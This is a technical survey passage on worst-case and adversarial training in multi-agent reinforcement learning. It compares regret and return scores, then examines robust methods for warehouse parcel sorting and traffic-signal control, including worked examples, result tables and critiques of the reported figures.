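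The term $\delta_k$ is the surprise at step $k$, which is the reward received plus the discounted value the agent predicts for its next situation, minus the value it predicted for the present one. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later surprises. The maximum removes cases where the agent does worse than it predicted, so the score is high only where it does better. If an agent expects to serve two soups and does so, the score is close to zero, even if ten were possible.

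MAESTRO's list of stored layouts filled up with easy ones during training, while the return-based method collected more and more very hard ones. True regret would not favour layouts the agent had mastered. Rutherford and colleagues found a similar bias towards solved environments in single-robot navigation. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposed a new approximation partly to correct this bias. When Rutherford and colleagues replaced the approximations with a score close to true regret, using only solvable environments, that score performed about as well as learnability.

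*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) compares the scores more directly, choosing partners by return and by regret in two games. Regret could be computed exactly in one of them, a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing. Training on the lowest return gave a worst-case return of 3.00 and a worst-case regret of 9.00, compared with 2.26 and 3.79 for training on the highest regret. Here the return score harmed cooperation, because the lowest-return adversary kept choosing a partner who always defected and the agent never learned what to do with a cooperative one. Over three rounds, two agents who always defect earn 3 each and two cooperators earn 12 each, a difference of 9 that matches the worst-case regret.

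The second game was a cooking task similar to Overcooked. Villin and colleagues had to estimate the best possible return in each scenario by training another agent for ten million steps. This time the return score did better than the regret score on a standard set of test scenarios, with a higher worst-case return (225 against 149) and even a lower worst-case regret (118 against 187). They suggest their estimates may have been too rough. The cooking results come from only three seeds, but together the results from the two games suggest that You and colleagues' finding applies mostly to estimated regret.

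### The objection that worst-case training is too pessimistic

Real faults and disruptions seldom do the greatest possible damage, so a policy that prepares for the most damaging attacker can be far from optimal against an ordinary fault or an attacker with some other aim. Kazari and Dán (2026) make this objection in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, which considers teams in which one agent has broken down or come under an attacker's control. They add that the search for the worst attacker may settle on a less damaging one, and that a team trained against a single attacker may fail against others.

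Their experiments show that pessimism can lower performance. In a food-gathering game with no attack, three earlier robust methods scored 0.59, 0.71 and 0.79, while ordinary training scored 0.97.

Their own method, BATPAL, keeps the idea of a worst case but looks for one at each of several levels of severity. It measures severity by the damage an attack does to an ordinary team:

$$\eta = \frac{V_{\max} - V}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}}$$

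Here $V_{\max}$ is the ordinary team's return without an attack, $V$ its return under this attack, and $V_{\min}$ its return under the worst attack on the same agent. BATPAL divides the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal bands and trains one attacker per band for each agent that might be compromised. The team learns to infer from its observations which type of attacker it faces, if any.

Kazari and Dán prove that, if the agents can observe the full state, a policy trained for the worst attack in band $k$ has a regret of at most $k(V_{\max} - V_{\min})/K$ against any attack in that band. Suppose $V_{\max}$ is 100, $V_{\min}$ is 20 and there are four bands. The ordinary team earns at least 80 against any attack in the mildest band, and no team can earn more than 100, so the regret is at most 20. In the most severe band the bound is 80, the same as with a single worst case. Using bands therefore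 improves the guarantee only against milder attacks, and this assumes that the team knows which band it faces.

In a StarCraft II battle with five agents, BATPAL won 98% of games without an attack. Against three attacks that it had not trained on, it won 72%, 52% and 71%, while the best of the three earlier robust methods won 35%, 27% and 74%. Against the mildest of its own training attacks, it did worse than two of the earlier methods, winning 66% of games while they won 84% and 79%. Variety alone doesn't explain its gains, because training against four fixed attackers instead of the severity bands reduced its win rate against the second unfamiliar attack from 52% to 14%.

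This answers much of the objection for compromised agents, the only case Kazari and Dán tested. A traffic designer could try the same approach by sorting demand patterns into bands by how much they slow an ordinary controller, then training on the worst pattern in each band.

### Which score suits which problem

Lowest reward is a suitable score when the designer has a short list of realistic groups and the team must not fall below some level of performance. The warehouse and traffic adversaries in Liu et al. and Pei et al. fit this description. Before training, the designer should run several different policies on each group and remove any group where they all earn about the same low return.

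Regret is the better choice when the best possible return varies widely across the generated environments and a planning program or a strong reference policy can supply that return. If the agents lack information that the best policy would use, the designer should also mix in random environments or apply Beukman and colleagues' refinement.

If the best possible return is unknown but each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, learnability is a better score than a rough estimate of regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability for this reason. However, learnability requires many extra simulations to measure success rates, and it doesn't apply directly to quantities such as waiting time. For those, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns.

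When an agent must cooperate with unfamiliar partners, treating the partner with the lowest return as the worst case is reasonable if every partner is competent enough for the pair to do well. If some partners make success impossible, the designer should remove them first or use regret with a reliable estimate of the best return possible with each partner.

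## Predicting the worst group in a parcel-sorting warehouse

At each decision, an adversary with a fixed list of groups still has to work out which one is worst. Liu and colleagues at Amazon Robotics used a contextual bandit for this in their simulated sorting warehouse.

### The sorting task

Packages arrive at stations around the edge of a sorting floor, and mobile robots carry them to chutes in the middle. Each chute serves one destination at a time, but a busy destination may need several chutes. To limit congestion, the warehouse caps how many robots can head for any one chute. If a destination has too few chutes, robots take its surplus packages to a separate chute that returns them to the start, where they compete with new arrivals. Liu and colleagues call this recirculation. Shen, McClosky and colleagues describe an earlier version of the system, without the robust training, in *Multi-Agent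 Reinforcement Learning for Resource Allocation in Large-Scale Robotic Warehouse Sortation Centers*.

A fixed allocation of chutes works badly during peaks. In Shen and colleagues' simulation, one destination received over 3,000 packages in its busiest hour, while the 11 chutes permanently assigned to it could handle 1,100. A policy that never reassigned chutes left more than 25,000 packages unsorted each hour.

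Liu and colleagues make each destination an agent that asks for chutes as they become free. In their large simulation, an agent observes how many of its packages have recirculated so far, how many chutes are available and how many it already has. It then asks for between 0 and 10 new ones. Its reward is

$$r_t^i = -\text{recirc}_t^i - 2a_t^i$$

where $\text{recirc}_t^i$ is the number of packages recirculating for destination $i$ and $a_t^i$ is the number of new chutes. With 30 packages recirculating and 4 new chutes, the reward is −38. The charge for chutes discourages an agent from taking ones it doesn't need.

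Liu and colleagues' agents don't observe which group the day's arrivals come from. Shen and colleagues' agents could see part of the next hour's arrivals, but these agents have to infer a surge from the packages that have already recirculated. So they need an allocation that works reasonably well before they know what sort of day it is.

### Local values and the chute limit

With 120 destinations and 11 options each, there are about $10^{125}$ joint actions, far too many for a Q-function that scores each one separately. Liu and colleagues write the team's Q-function as a sum of local ones:

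$$Q_\theta(s,a) = Q'_\theta(1, s^1, a^1) + Q'_\theta(2, s^2, a^2) + \dots + Q'_\theta(N, s^N, a^N)$$

One neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes all the local values, taking the destination's number $i$ as one input. It has to score only 1,320 combinations of destination and request in any state.

The sum leaves out the delays that robots heading for neighbouring chutes cause one another, so Shen and colleagues also gave each local function the observations of neighbouring destinations. They warn that if neighbours affect the reward, local functions can't learn the correct values without these observations. Liu and colleagues' formula uses only the destination's own observations.

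If every destination simply took its preferred number of chutes, the total could exceed the supply. These invented local values show the problem for three destinations when three chutes are free:

| New chutes | Leeds | York | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −220 | −180 | −120 |
| 1 | −160 | −140 | −110 |
| 2 | −130 | −128 | −112 |
| 3 | −125 | −130 | −114 |

Leeds would prefer three chutes, York two and Hull one, which makes six. An integer program, a standard optimisation method for whole-number choices, finds the best allocation within the limit $M$:

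$$\max_{a^1,\dots,a^N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q'_\theta(i,s^i,a^i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} a^i \le M$$

Here it gives two chutes to Leeds, one to York and none to Hull, for a total value of −390. No other allocation of three chutes scores higher.

Because the limit appears only in this program, Shen and colleagues could change it without retraining. They trained a policy with 100 movable chutes and ran it with 80 and with 120. However, their learning rule ignores the limit when it estimates future reward. It assumes that each destination will get its preferred number of chutes at the next step, which is too optimistic when chutes are scarce.

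### Why a small worst-case error is not enough

The Q-function learns by comparing its value for a state and joint action with a target, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The difference is called the Bellman error. Ordinary training reduces the average squared error.

In reinforcement learning, the Bellman error measures how well the Q-function predicts rewards, not how good those rewards are. If a group reliably causes a disaster, the Q-function can predict it perfectly. Group distributionally robust optimisation could therefore overlook that group if it were applied directly, by reducing the squared error on whichever group has the largest. This approach works for the image classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues because a classifier's error is what one wants to reduce.

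Suppose the team must choose between two allocations for a single step, with these invented rewards:

| Allocation | Reward under group A | Reward under group B | Value with the smallest worst-case error | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −90 | −50 | −90 |
| 2 | −50 | −60 | −55 | −60 |

The Q-function isn't given which group will occur, so it has one value for each allocation. The value that minimizes the larger of the two groups' errors is halfway between their rewards, which is −50 for allocation 1 and −55 for allocation 2. A team that acts on these values chooses allocation 1 and risks a reward of −90, even though allocation 2 never earns less than −60.

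Liu and colleagues therefore put the worst case into the target itself. Their robust Bellman operator, the rule that turns one estimate of the Q-function into the next, is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}(\tilde{Q})(s,a) = \min_{g}\, \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_g}\big[r(s,a;X)\big] + \gamma \max_{a'} \tilde{Q}(s',a')$$

Here $X$ is the pattern of arrivals, $P_g$ is its distribution under group $g$, and $r$ is the team reward. The operator takes the lowest expected immediate reward over the groups and adds the discounted value of the best allocation in the next state $s'$. In the example, which has no next state, it gives −90 and −60, so the team chooses allocation 2. Checking the groups one at a time is enough because no mixture of them gives a lower expected reward than the worst single group.

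Liu and colleagues prove that the operator is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different Q-functions multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the gap starts at 100, it is at most 35 after ten rounds. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore leads to the same final values from any starting point. This guarantee holds only when the values are calculated exactly, so it doesn't cover a neural network that approximates them. The proof also assumes that arrivals affect the reward but not the next state, which is untrue in the large warehouse, where they use an approximation.

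### One worst group for the whole team

The minimum in the operator applies to the team reward, so all destinations face the same group. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can miss the best joint action if each prepares for its own worst case.

Suppose each of two destinations can make a cautious request, which earns −6 under either group, or a bold one. Under group A, a bold request earns the first destination 0 and the second −10. Under group B, these rewards are reversed. If each destination assumes the group that is worst for it, it expects −10 from a bold request and makes a cautious one instead, so the team earns −12. If both had made bold requests, the team would have earned −10 under either group.

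Qu and colleagues prove that a shared worst case makes the local choices agree with the best joint choice, provided the team's value is exactly a sum of local values under every model in the ambiguity set. But the minimum of such sums over groups may not itself be a sum of local values. In the example, the team's worst-case value is −10 if both destinations are bold, −12 if both are cautious and −16 if they differ. If these were sums of local values, the two matching cases would have the same total as the two mixed cases, but the totals are −22 and −32. Liu and colleagues' sum of local Q-functions can therefore only approximate the worst-case value, even if a sum would be exact for each group separately.

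### Training the bandit

The operator needs the worst group for every state and joint action that comes up in training. Simulating every group would be too slow, so the bandit predicts the reward under each group instead. Its context is the state and joint action, and its options are the groups.

They start with a policy that they have already trained in the ordinary way. This old policy controls the warehouse while the bandit learns:

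1. The simulator starts a new day under a random group.
2. The old policy chooses the allocation with the highest value.
3. With probability $\varepsilon$, the bandit picks a group at random. Otherwise, it picks the group with the lowest predicted reward for this state and allocation.
4. The simulator runs one time step with arrivals from that group and returns the reward and the next state.
5. The program stores the state, allocation, group, reward and next state in memory.
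6. It draws a random batch of stored steps and adjusts the bandit's parameters $\psi$ to reduce the squared prediction error.
7. It reduces $\varepsilon$ and returns to item 2, or to item 1 if the day is over.

The error in item 6 is

$$L(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_{\text{CB}}(s,a,g;\psi) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_g}[r(s,a;X)]\big)^2\Big]$$

where $Q_{\text{CB}}$ is the bandit's prediction. One simulated step gives a random reward, not the expected one, but the prediction with the smallest average squared error over many such steps is their mean. Unlike the team's target, this formula contains no future value.

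The random choices in item 3 help correct the bandit's wrong predictions. Suppose the bandit predicts −30 for a group whose true expected reward is −80, and −60 for another group. Without random choices, it would keep choosing the second group and never collect the data that would show the first is worse.

The allocations have no similar source of variation, because the old policy always takes the one it rates highest. Liu and colleagues say that this covers the relevant situations well enough in the warehouse, and they suggest random actions for other applications. The new team will still make requests that the old policy would not have made, and the bandit has to extrapolate for these.

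### Training the team against the frozen bandit

Once the bandit has learned, Liu and colleagues stop updating it and train a new policy with the robust Q-function $\tilde{Q}$:

1. The simulator starts a new day under a random group.
2. With a small probability, the team tries a random allocation. Otherwise, it takes the one with the highest $\tilde{Q}$ within the chute limit.
3. The bandit predicts the reward of that allocation under every group and names the group with the lowest prediction.
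4. The simulator runs one time step with arrivals from the named group.
5. The program stores the result and draws a batch of stored steps.
6. It adjusts $\tilde{Q}$ towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next allocation.
7. It makes random allocations slightly rarer and continues from item 2, or from item 1 at the end of the day.

The bandit chooses after the team because $\tilde{Q}(s,a)$ is supposed to be the worst-case value of each allocation. An allocation that neglects Hull may do worst in a week when Hull is busy, while one that neglects York has a different worst week.

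The Leeds, York and Hull example can illustrate one step. Treat the values in that table as the current $\tilde{Q}$, so the team gives two chutes to Leeds and one to York, with a total value of −390. Suppose there are three groups, and the bandit predicts these rewards for the allocation:

| Group | Predicted reward |
|---|---|
| A (ordinary week) | −40 |
| B (busy week for Hull) | −75 |
| C (busy week for York) | −60 |

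The bandit names group B. The simulator draws arrivals from it, and 70 packages recirculate. The three new chutes cost another 6, so the reward is −76. If the best allocation in the next state has a value of −380 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is

$$-76 + 0.9 \times (-380) = -418$$

The current value of −390 was too high, so the update lowers it towards −418. Under group A, a reward of −40 would have given a target of −382 and raised the value instead. After many updates that lower the value, allocations that leave Hull with no new chutes have lower estimated values, and the integer program starts to select others.

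The target uses the simulated reward of −76, not the predicted −75. The bandit's predictions affect the target only by selecting the group, so a prediction of −150 for group B would have given the same target. If the bandit had wrongly selected group C, and the simulated reward had been −60, the target would have been −402, which is too high but still better than the one from group A. Selecting the wrong group can only make the expected target too high, since no group has a lower expected reward than the true worst one.

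### Results in the small warehouse

Liu and colleagues' small simulation has 10 chutes, 20 destinations and 9 groups. Each day lasts five hours and has ten decisions, with 1,200 packages arriving between one decision and the next. A chute can take any number of packages, so a package recirculates only if its destination has no chute. They trained each kind of policy for 300 episodes, and these are the averages over the nine groups:

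| Training | Recirculation rate | Packages recirculated out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.16% ± 2.35 | 259 |
| Robust, random group at each step | 1.56% ± 1.45 | 187 |
| Robust, group named by the bandit | 0.56% ± 0.18 | 68 |
| Robust, exhaustive search | 0.55% ± 0.13 | 66 |
| A separate policy for each group | 0.53% ± 0.14 | 63 |

Comparing random groups with the bandit shows the effect of adversarial choice most clearly, because the two methods differ in only one line of the algorithm. Both policies train on the same nine groups, but predicting the worst one instead of choosing at random cuts recirculation by 64%. The spread also narrows considerably, which suggests that the worst groups improved most, but the table doesn't give the worst-case group reward.

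Exhaustive search improves on the bandit by only 0.01 percentage points, or between one and two packages a day, so the bandit's mistakes have little effect. Using one policy for every group is also only very slightly worse than using separate policies. Ordinary training used the nine groups too, so missing data can't explain its higher rate.

This warehouse is an easy test because most packages go to low-numbered destinations in every group. Each group's destinations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 and a mean from −4 to 4, cut off so that every package goes to a destination between 1 and 20. Even in the group with the highest mean, only 0.14% of packages go to destinations 11 to 20. Once the chutes are in place, a fixed plan that gives one chute to each of the first ten destinations would recirculate at most 0.14% of packages in any group.

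The same plan is also best on average, so average and worst-case performance barely conflict in this warehouse. Ordinary training would therefore arrive at a similar allocation if it learned well enough. The bandit seems to have sped up learning by giving the team more of the packages it was neglecting. None of the trained policies reached 0.14%, perhaps because the chutes aren't all in place at the start of the day.

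The worst group is easy to predict here too. If a policy covers the low-numbered destinations and misses some of the higher ones, its worst group is always the one with the highest mean. The bandit performs about as well as exhaustive search, which is good evidence that the method works when the worst group is this predictable, but weaker evidence that it works in a warehouse where the worst group keeps changing.

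### Results in the large warehouse

The large simulation has 187 chutes, 120 destinations and the 21 groups from four years of records. A day lasts 11 hours, with a decision every five minutes. Packages recirculate if they exceed a chute's capacity or miss their departure. Liu and colleagues trained both the robust and the ordinary policy for 200 episodes, then tested them on newly simulated days from every group.

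They report that robust training reduced the recirculation rate by an average of 79.97% and increased throughput, the number of packages sorted, by 5.62%. But the robust policy trained on all 21 groups, while the ordinary one trained only on the five from Year 4. The 80% reduction therefore combines the effects of broader training data and of choosing the worst group.

The results for individual groups, in an appendix to the preprint, show how much the year matters. Averaging them by year gives:

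| Year | Groups | Average fall in recirculation rate | Average change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 94.5% | +27.3% |
| 2 | 6 | 86.7% | +4.9% |
| 3 | 5 | 84.2% | +7.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 61.7% | +2.6% |
| All | 21 | 82.0% | +10.2% |

The gain is smallest in Year 4, the only year that both policies had trained on, but the 61.7% fall there is still large. Surprisingly, the ordinary policy lost on its own data, so unfamiliar groups are unlikely to explain the whole result. But the robust policy may also have benefited from the variety of its training, so the Year 4 figure doesn't isolate the value of an adversary.

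Isolating the bandit's contribution would require a comparison with a policy trained on random draws from all 21 groups. Liu and colleagues trained such a policy in the large warehouse and describe it as less robust than the bandit version, but they don't include it in the tables of recirculation results. The 80% figure therefore doesn't estimate what the bandit contributed, though it may be the relevant figure for an operator who has a controller trained on the latest year and is considering a replacement.

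In two Year 4 groups, the robust policy's throughput was 0.99% and 5.85% lower than the ordinary policy's, although its recirculation rate was also lower, by 34% and 57%. Liu and colleagues call the ordinary policy's advantage marginal and attribute it to specialisation on Year 4. The larger loss is about the size of the average gain they report, so "marginal" seems to understate it. The reward probably explains part of the loss, since it penalises recirculation and chute use but gives no credit for each package sorted.

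Separate policies for each group reduced recirculation by 85.42%, compared with 79.97% for the single robust policy. The robust policy therefore left about 37% more recirculation than the separate policies (20.03% of the original rate, compared with 14.58%). Using one policy for all groups evidently reduces performance more here than in the small warehouse.

The published averages also don't match the appendix. Simple averages over the 21 groups are 82.0% for the recirculation rate and 10.2% for throughput, but the published figures are 79.97% and 5.62%. Weighting the groups unequally could explain both of these differences, but not the one in the number of packages recirculated. Liu and colleagues report an average reduction of 33.64% for that measure, while the smallest reduction for any group in the appendix is 36.71%, and a weighted average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.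 Either the two tables measure different things or one of them contains a mistake.

The abstract of the version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning still gives the average as 80%. A plain-language summary on the conference website says "up to 80%", which doesn't fit the appendix either, since 15 of the 21 groups improved by more than that. Recirculation fell in every group, so the direction of the result isn't in doubt. But for confidentiality, Liu and colleagues publish only relative changes for the large warehouse, so readers can't work out which group was worst for the robust policy or how bad it was.

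To test the robust policy outside the ambiguity set, Liu and colleagues compared it with two ordinary policies that performed equally well, one trained on a distribution inside the set and the other on one outside it. The robust policy kept its recirculation low in both comparisons, so its advantage wasn't confined to mixtures of the recorded groups. But a distribution outside the set isn't necessarily difficult. For example, a week with packages spread evenly over all destinations might not be a mixture of any recorded weeks, and it could still be easier to sort than all of them.

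## Generating adversarial traffic by mixing demand patterns

Liu and colleagues' warehouse bandit picks one recorded group at a time. Pei and colleagues adapted the idea to their nine traffic lights, but their adversary has far more options because it blends eight demand patterns into traffic that may match none of them.

### The traffic lights

Drivers enter a junction from four sides. From each side, turning left counts as one movement and going straight or right counts as another, for eight in total. For each movement, the controller receives eight numbers: its type, the distances and speeds of the two closest vehicles, the density and mean speed of the traffic, and the queue length as a fraction of ten vehicles. For its own signal and those of its four neighbours, it also receives the current phase, the time since the last change, and whether the lights are between phases.

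Two of the eight phases serve straight and right-turning traffic from opposite sides, two serve left turns from opposite sides, and four serve all traffic from a single side. Each phase change requires five seconds of yellow and red lights, although traffic that has a green light in both phases can keep moving.

If $v_i$ stands for the rescaled mean speed on the roads into junction $i$ and $q_i$ for the rescaled queue there, the junction's local reward is

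$$r_i = \alpha v_i - \beta q_i$$

with the same weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at every junction. The shared policy learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that makes well-rewarded actions more likely but limits how far each update can move the policy.

### Eight patterns with the same total

Each demand pattern is a table of hourly flows between the 12 outer edges of the grid. For the recorded pattern, Pei and colleagues counted the trips between each pair of edges in 20 recordings of vehicles in central Athens. They found the result too balanced to test a controller properly, so they designed seven more patterns. One is nearly even, two send traffic towards or away from the centre, two follow north–south and east–west corridors, and two cross the city diagonally.

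All eight demand patterns are scaled to 5,000 vehicles an hour, so every blend also has 5,000. The adversary can therefore redirect traffic but can't add any, and the team never trains with more cars overall.

### How the estimator learns

The worst-case estimator acts once every 600 seconds, a period that Pei and colleagues call a window:

1. The program calculates the average speed and density at each junction over the last window, which gives 18 numbers.
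2. From these numbers, the estimator's neural network produces a probability distribution over sets of eight weights. The weights can't be negative, and they sum to 1.
3. The program draws one set of weights and uses it to blend the patterns.
4. Vehicles enter the grid at the blended rates for 600 seconds while the junctions choose their phases every second.
5. The program adds up the time that vehicles spent queueing, and this total is the estimator's reward.

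If $\lambda^{(k)}$ is the list of flows in pattern $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, the blended demand is

$$\lambda_{\text{mix}}(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k \lambda^{(k)}$$

For example, suppose a road carries 600 vehicles an hour in the inbound pattern and 200 in the north–south pattern. With weights of 70% and 30%, it carries 480.

After each episode, the program draws a batch $B$ of stored windows and adjusts the estimator's parameters $\psi$ to increase

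$$J_{\text{CB}}(\psi; B) = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{\tau \in B} r_\tau \log \pi_\psi(w_\tau \mid s_\tau)$$

where $s_\tau$ is the 18 numbers, $w_\tau$ the weights, $r_\tau$ the waiting time and $\pi_\psi$ the estimator's policy. This is a policy-gradient method. A blend that caused 20 hours of waiting gets twice as strong a push as one that caused 10. Every blend in the batch gets some push, but probabilities must sum to 1, so the blends that cause more waiting gain at the expense of the others.

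That reasoning holds if the stored windows come from the estimator's current policy, but the published algorithm draws them from a memory that it doesn't clear between episodes. Suppose the memory contains equal numbers of two blends tried in the same traffic, one with 20 hours of waiting and one with 10. The formula's value is then highest when the estimator picks the worse blend two-thirds of the time, rather than every time. Old data could therefore stop the estimator from settling on the worst blend.

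The whole procedure has three stages:

1. The junctions learn from scratch under even demand, in episodes of 15 minutes.
2. The junctions' policy stays fixed while the estimator learns which blends cause it the most waiting. Each episode lasts 16 windows, or 2 hours and 40 minutes.
3. The estimator stays fixed while the junctions continue training on the blends it selects, in episodes of the same length.

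### Differences from the warehouse bandit

The bandit of Liu and colleagues can predict a reward for every group because there are few groups. There are infinitely many blends of demand patterns, so the traffic estimator learns directly which weights to output, without predicting the waiting time. Researchers therefore can't check it as Liu and colleagues checked their bandit, by comparing predictions with simulated results.

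The order of play also differs. The warehouse bandit moves after the team, but the traffic estimator first fixes the demand for the next ten minutes, and the junctions then have that time to respond.

Liu and colleagues built the worst case into the learning target, whereas Pei and colleagues left PPO unchanged and altered only the traffic it trains on. Pei's method is easier to add to an existing controller, but it has no equivalent of the robust Bellman operator or its convergence proof.

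### When a blend is worse than every pattern in it

Let $W(\lambda)$ be the expected waiting time in one window when vehicles arrive at rates $\lambda$, for a given controller and initial traffic. If the adversary mixed distributions, as in the warehouse, a single pattern would always be worst.

The traffic adversary mixes flow rates instead, which gives a waiting time of $W(\sum_k w_k \lambda^{(k)})$. A single pattern is still guaranteed to be worst if $W$ is convex, meaning that its value at a blend never exceeds the same blend of its values:

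$$W\Big(\sum_k w_k \lambda^{(k)}\Big) \;\le\; \sum_k w_k W(\lambda^{(k)}) \;\le\; \max_k W(\lambda^{(k)})$$

Whether $W$ is convex depends partly on the controller. For example, a junction might be able to discharge 1,800 vehicles per hour of green light from each direction. One pattern sends 1,600 vehicles an hour from the north, another sends 1,600 from the east, and an equal blend sends 800 from each.

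A fixed controller gives each direction ten seconds of green in turn, with five seconds of clearance after each, so each direction can discharge 600 vehicles an hour. A responsive controller does the same when cars come from both directions, but if they all come from one, it leaves that light green. When arrivals exceed capacity by $x$ vehicles an hour, the growing queue costs drivers $x/72$ hours in total over ten minutes. Ignoring ordinary waits at a red light, the totals are:

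| Demand | Fixed controller | Responsive controller |
|---|---|---|
| All from the north | 13.9 hours | 0 |
| All from the east | 13.9 hours | 0 |
| Half from each | 5.6 hours | 5.6 hours |

The fixed controller does worst on the single patterns, while the responsive one does worst on the blend, so an adversary limited to single patterns would find no weakness in the responsive controller. Since training is supposed to make controllers more responsive, blends may matter more as the team improves. Queues that block a neighbouring junction can also make $W$ non-convex.

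Blending patterns can also make traffic milder. An equal blend of the inbound and outbound patterns, for instance, cancels much of the imbalance in both. Pei and colleagues don't report which weights their estimator chose. They tested both controllers only on single patterns, each held constant for an hour, so their worst-case figures don't cover the blends.

### Queues that outlast the window

The estimator's reward covers only ten minutes, so it misses the delay caused by queues that remain afterwards. Suppose blend A causes 10 hours of waiting and leaves 20 cars queueing at the end of the window. Blend B causes only 8 hours, because many of its cars are still on their way to the centre, but it leaves 100 cars queueing. If the queued cars don't move during the next window, they add 3.3 hours for A and 16.7 for B. Over 20 minutes, B causes 24.7 hours of waiting and A causes 13.3, yet the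 bandit learns to prefer A.

Queues left over from the previous window also count towards the reward, so a mild blend looks severe if it follows a bad one. The context partly corrects for this, since the estimator learns to compare blends in similar traffic. But two averages per junction don't show whether the queue is in the left-turn lanes or the straight ones, and the remaining differences make the reward noisier.

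The program already stores the 18 numbers from the end of each window, but the objective above does not use them. A full reinforcement learner would use them to estimate the value of later waiting. An adversary that planned ahead could build up a jam over several windows, though it would be harder to train and might produce sequences of demand that would not occur on a real morning.

### Results on nine patterns

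Pei and colleagues compared the controller from the first stage with the retrained one. They used the eight training patterns and a ninth, based on a road network in Sioux Falls, that neither controller had trained on. These are averages over ten simulated hours per pattern:

| Pattern | Queue before (vehicles) | Queue after | Change | Speed before (m/s) | Speed after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
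| 0 | 72.3 | 40.1 | −44% | 6.9 | 8.4 | +22% |
| 1 | 70.3 | 40.0 | −43% | 6.9 | 8.4 | +21% |
| 2 | 76.8 | 35.3 | −54% | 6.3 | 8.6 | +36% |
| 3 | 76.1 | 38.5 | −49% | 5.4 | 8.4 | +54% |
| 4 | 67.0 | 40.3 | −40% | 6.1 | 8.3 | +37% |
| 5 | 64.6 | 51.3 | −21% | 5.6 | 6.5 | +16% |
| 6 | 60.1 | 39.9 | −34% | 4.7 | 8.3 | +77% |
| 7 (Athens) | 105.2 | 32.9 | −69% | 4.9 | 8.7 | +77% |
| 8 (Sioux Falls, unseen) | 65.7 | 38.4 | −42% | 6.8 | 8.4 | +23% |

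The worst average queue fell by 51%, from 105.2 vehicles to 51.3, and the worst average speed rose by 38%, from 4.7 to 6.5 m/s. With 5,000 vehicles arriving each hour, those queues mean a driver spent roughly 76 seconds standing still before retraining and 37 seconds after. The two controllers performed about equally well in some individual runs. The ten runs vary the traffic but not the training, so they don't show how much a second retrained controller would differ from the first.

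Performance improved most on the Athens pattern, where the old controller had its worst queues, even though Pei and colleagues had considered that pattern too balanced to be a hard test. It improved least on Pattern 5, which became the worst pattern for both speed and queues. One would expect this if the estimator had found the old controller's main weakness and concentrated on it.

The other patterns fit that explanation less well. Pattern 6 had the lowest speed before retraining but also the shortest queues. Waiting time is roughly the queue length added up over time, so an estimator rewarded for waiting time would have gained little reward by favouring pattern 6. Yet speed rose by as much under pattern 6 as under pattern 7. The queue also fell by 42% under the unseen pattern, close to the average of 41% for the seven designed patterns. Much of the gain therefore looks like a general improvement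 in controlling the traffic lights.

### The missing comparison

Pei and colleagues attribute the improvement solely to the change in demand patterns during retraining. But the two controllers differ in other ways too:

| | Original controller | Retrained controller | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Even | Even, then blends of eight patterns | One pattern at a time |
| Vehicles per hour | 4,800 | 4,800, then 5,000 | 5,000 |
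| Length of an episode | 15 minutes | 15 minutes, then 2 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour |

The original controller had never trained on uneven demand or encountered the queues that build up after the first 15 minutes. The retrained controller also had 28% more simulated driving time.

One of the designed patterns is nearly even, so it closely resembles the original controller's training demand. Queues fell by at least 21% under every pattern, including that one. Unfamiliar demand can hardly explain the drop under the nearly even pattern, so the longer episodes or the additional training probably account for some of the gain.

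Isolating the estimator's contribution would require retraining the same original controller for the same time and with the same long episodes, but on random blends of the eight patterns. Nobody trained such a controller for the Athens grid. This comparison exists for the small warehouse of Liu and colleagues, where choosing groups at random achieved 38% of the total reduction in recirculated packages.

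How the random blends are drawn would matter. If every set of eight weights is equally likely, the largest weight averages only 34%, so most blends are fairly even and probably mild. A second comparison should therefore use one random pattern per window. A third, with long episodes of even demand, would show how much of the gain comes from episode length alone.

### What later traffic studies add

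Training on varied demand can help even without an adversary. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained one controller for a single junction on one demand pattern and another on three, then tested both on a very different pattern. The first controller delayed eastbound drivers more than a conventional controller tuned for the test pattern, while the second outperformed the conventional one on most movements. However, two of the second controller's three training patterns were closer to the test pattern, so it had to generalize less.

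Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control*, randomised the share of drivers making each turn at five junctions in Taoyuan, Taiwan. They trained all their controllers at peak volume. When each junction could also observe its neighbours, randomisation cut the average wait in unseen off-peak traffic from 50 to 44 seconds but lengthened the peak-time average from 215 to 231 seconds.

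Choosing environments deliberately does not always beat drawing them at random. *cMALC-D* (Satheesh, Powell and Wei, 2025) varied vehicle properties such as top speed and following distance, rather than demand. One method it tested, prioritised level replay, returns to environments where the agents' value predictions were most wrong. This method gave shorter waits than random environments on two road networks and longer waits on a third, but only one of these differences exceeded the reported spread. Training in a single fixed environment did better than both methods on two of the networks.

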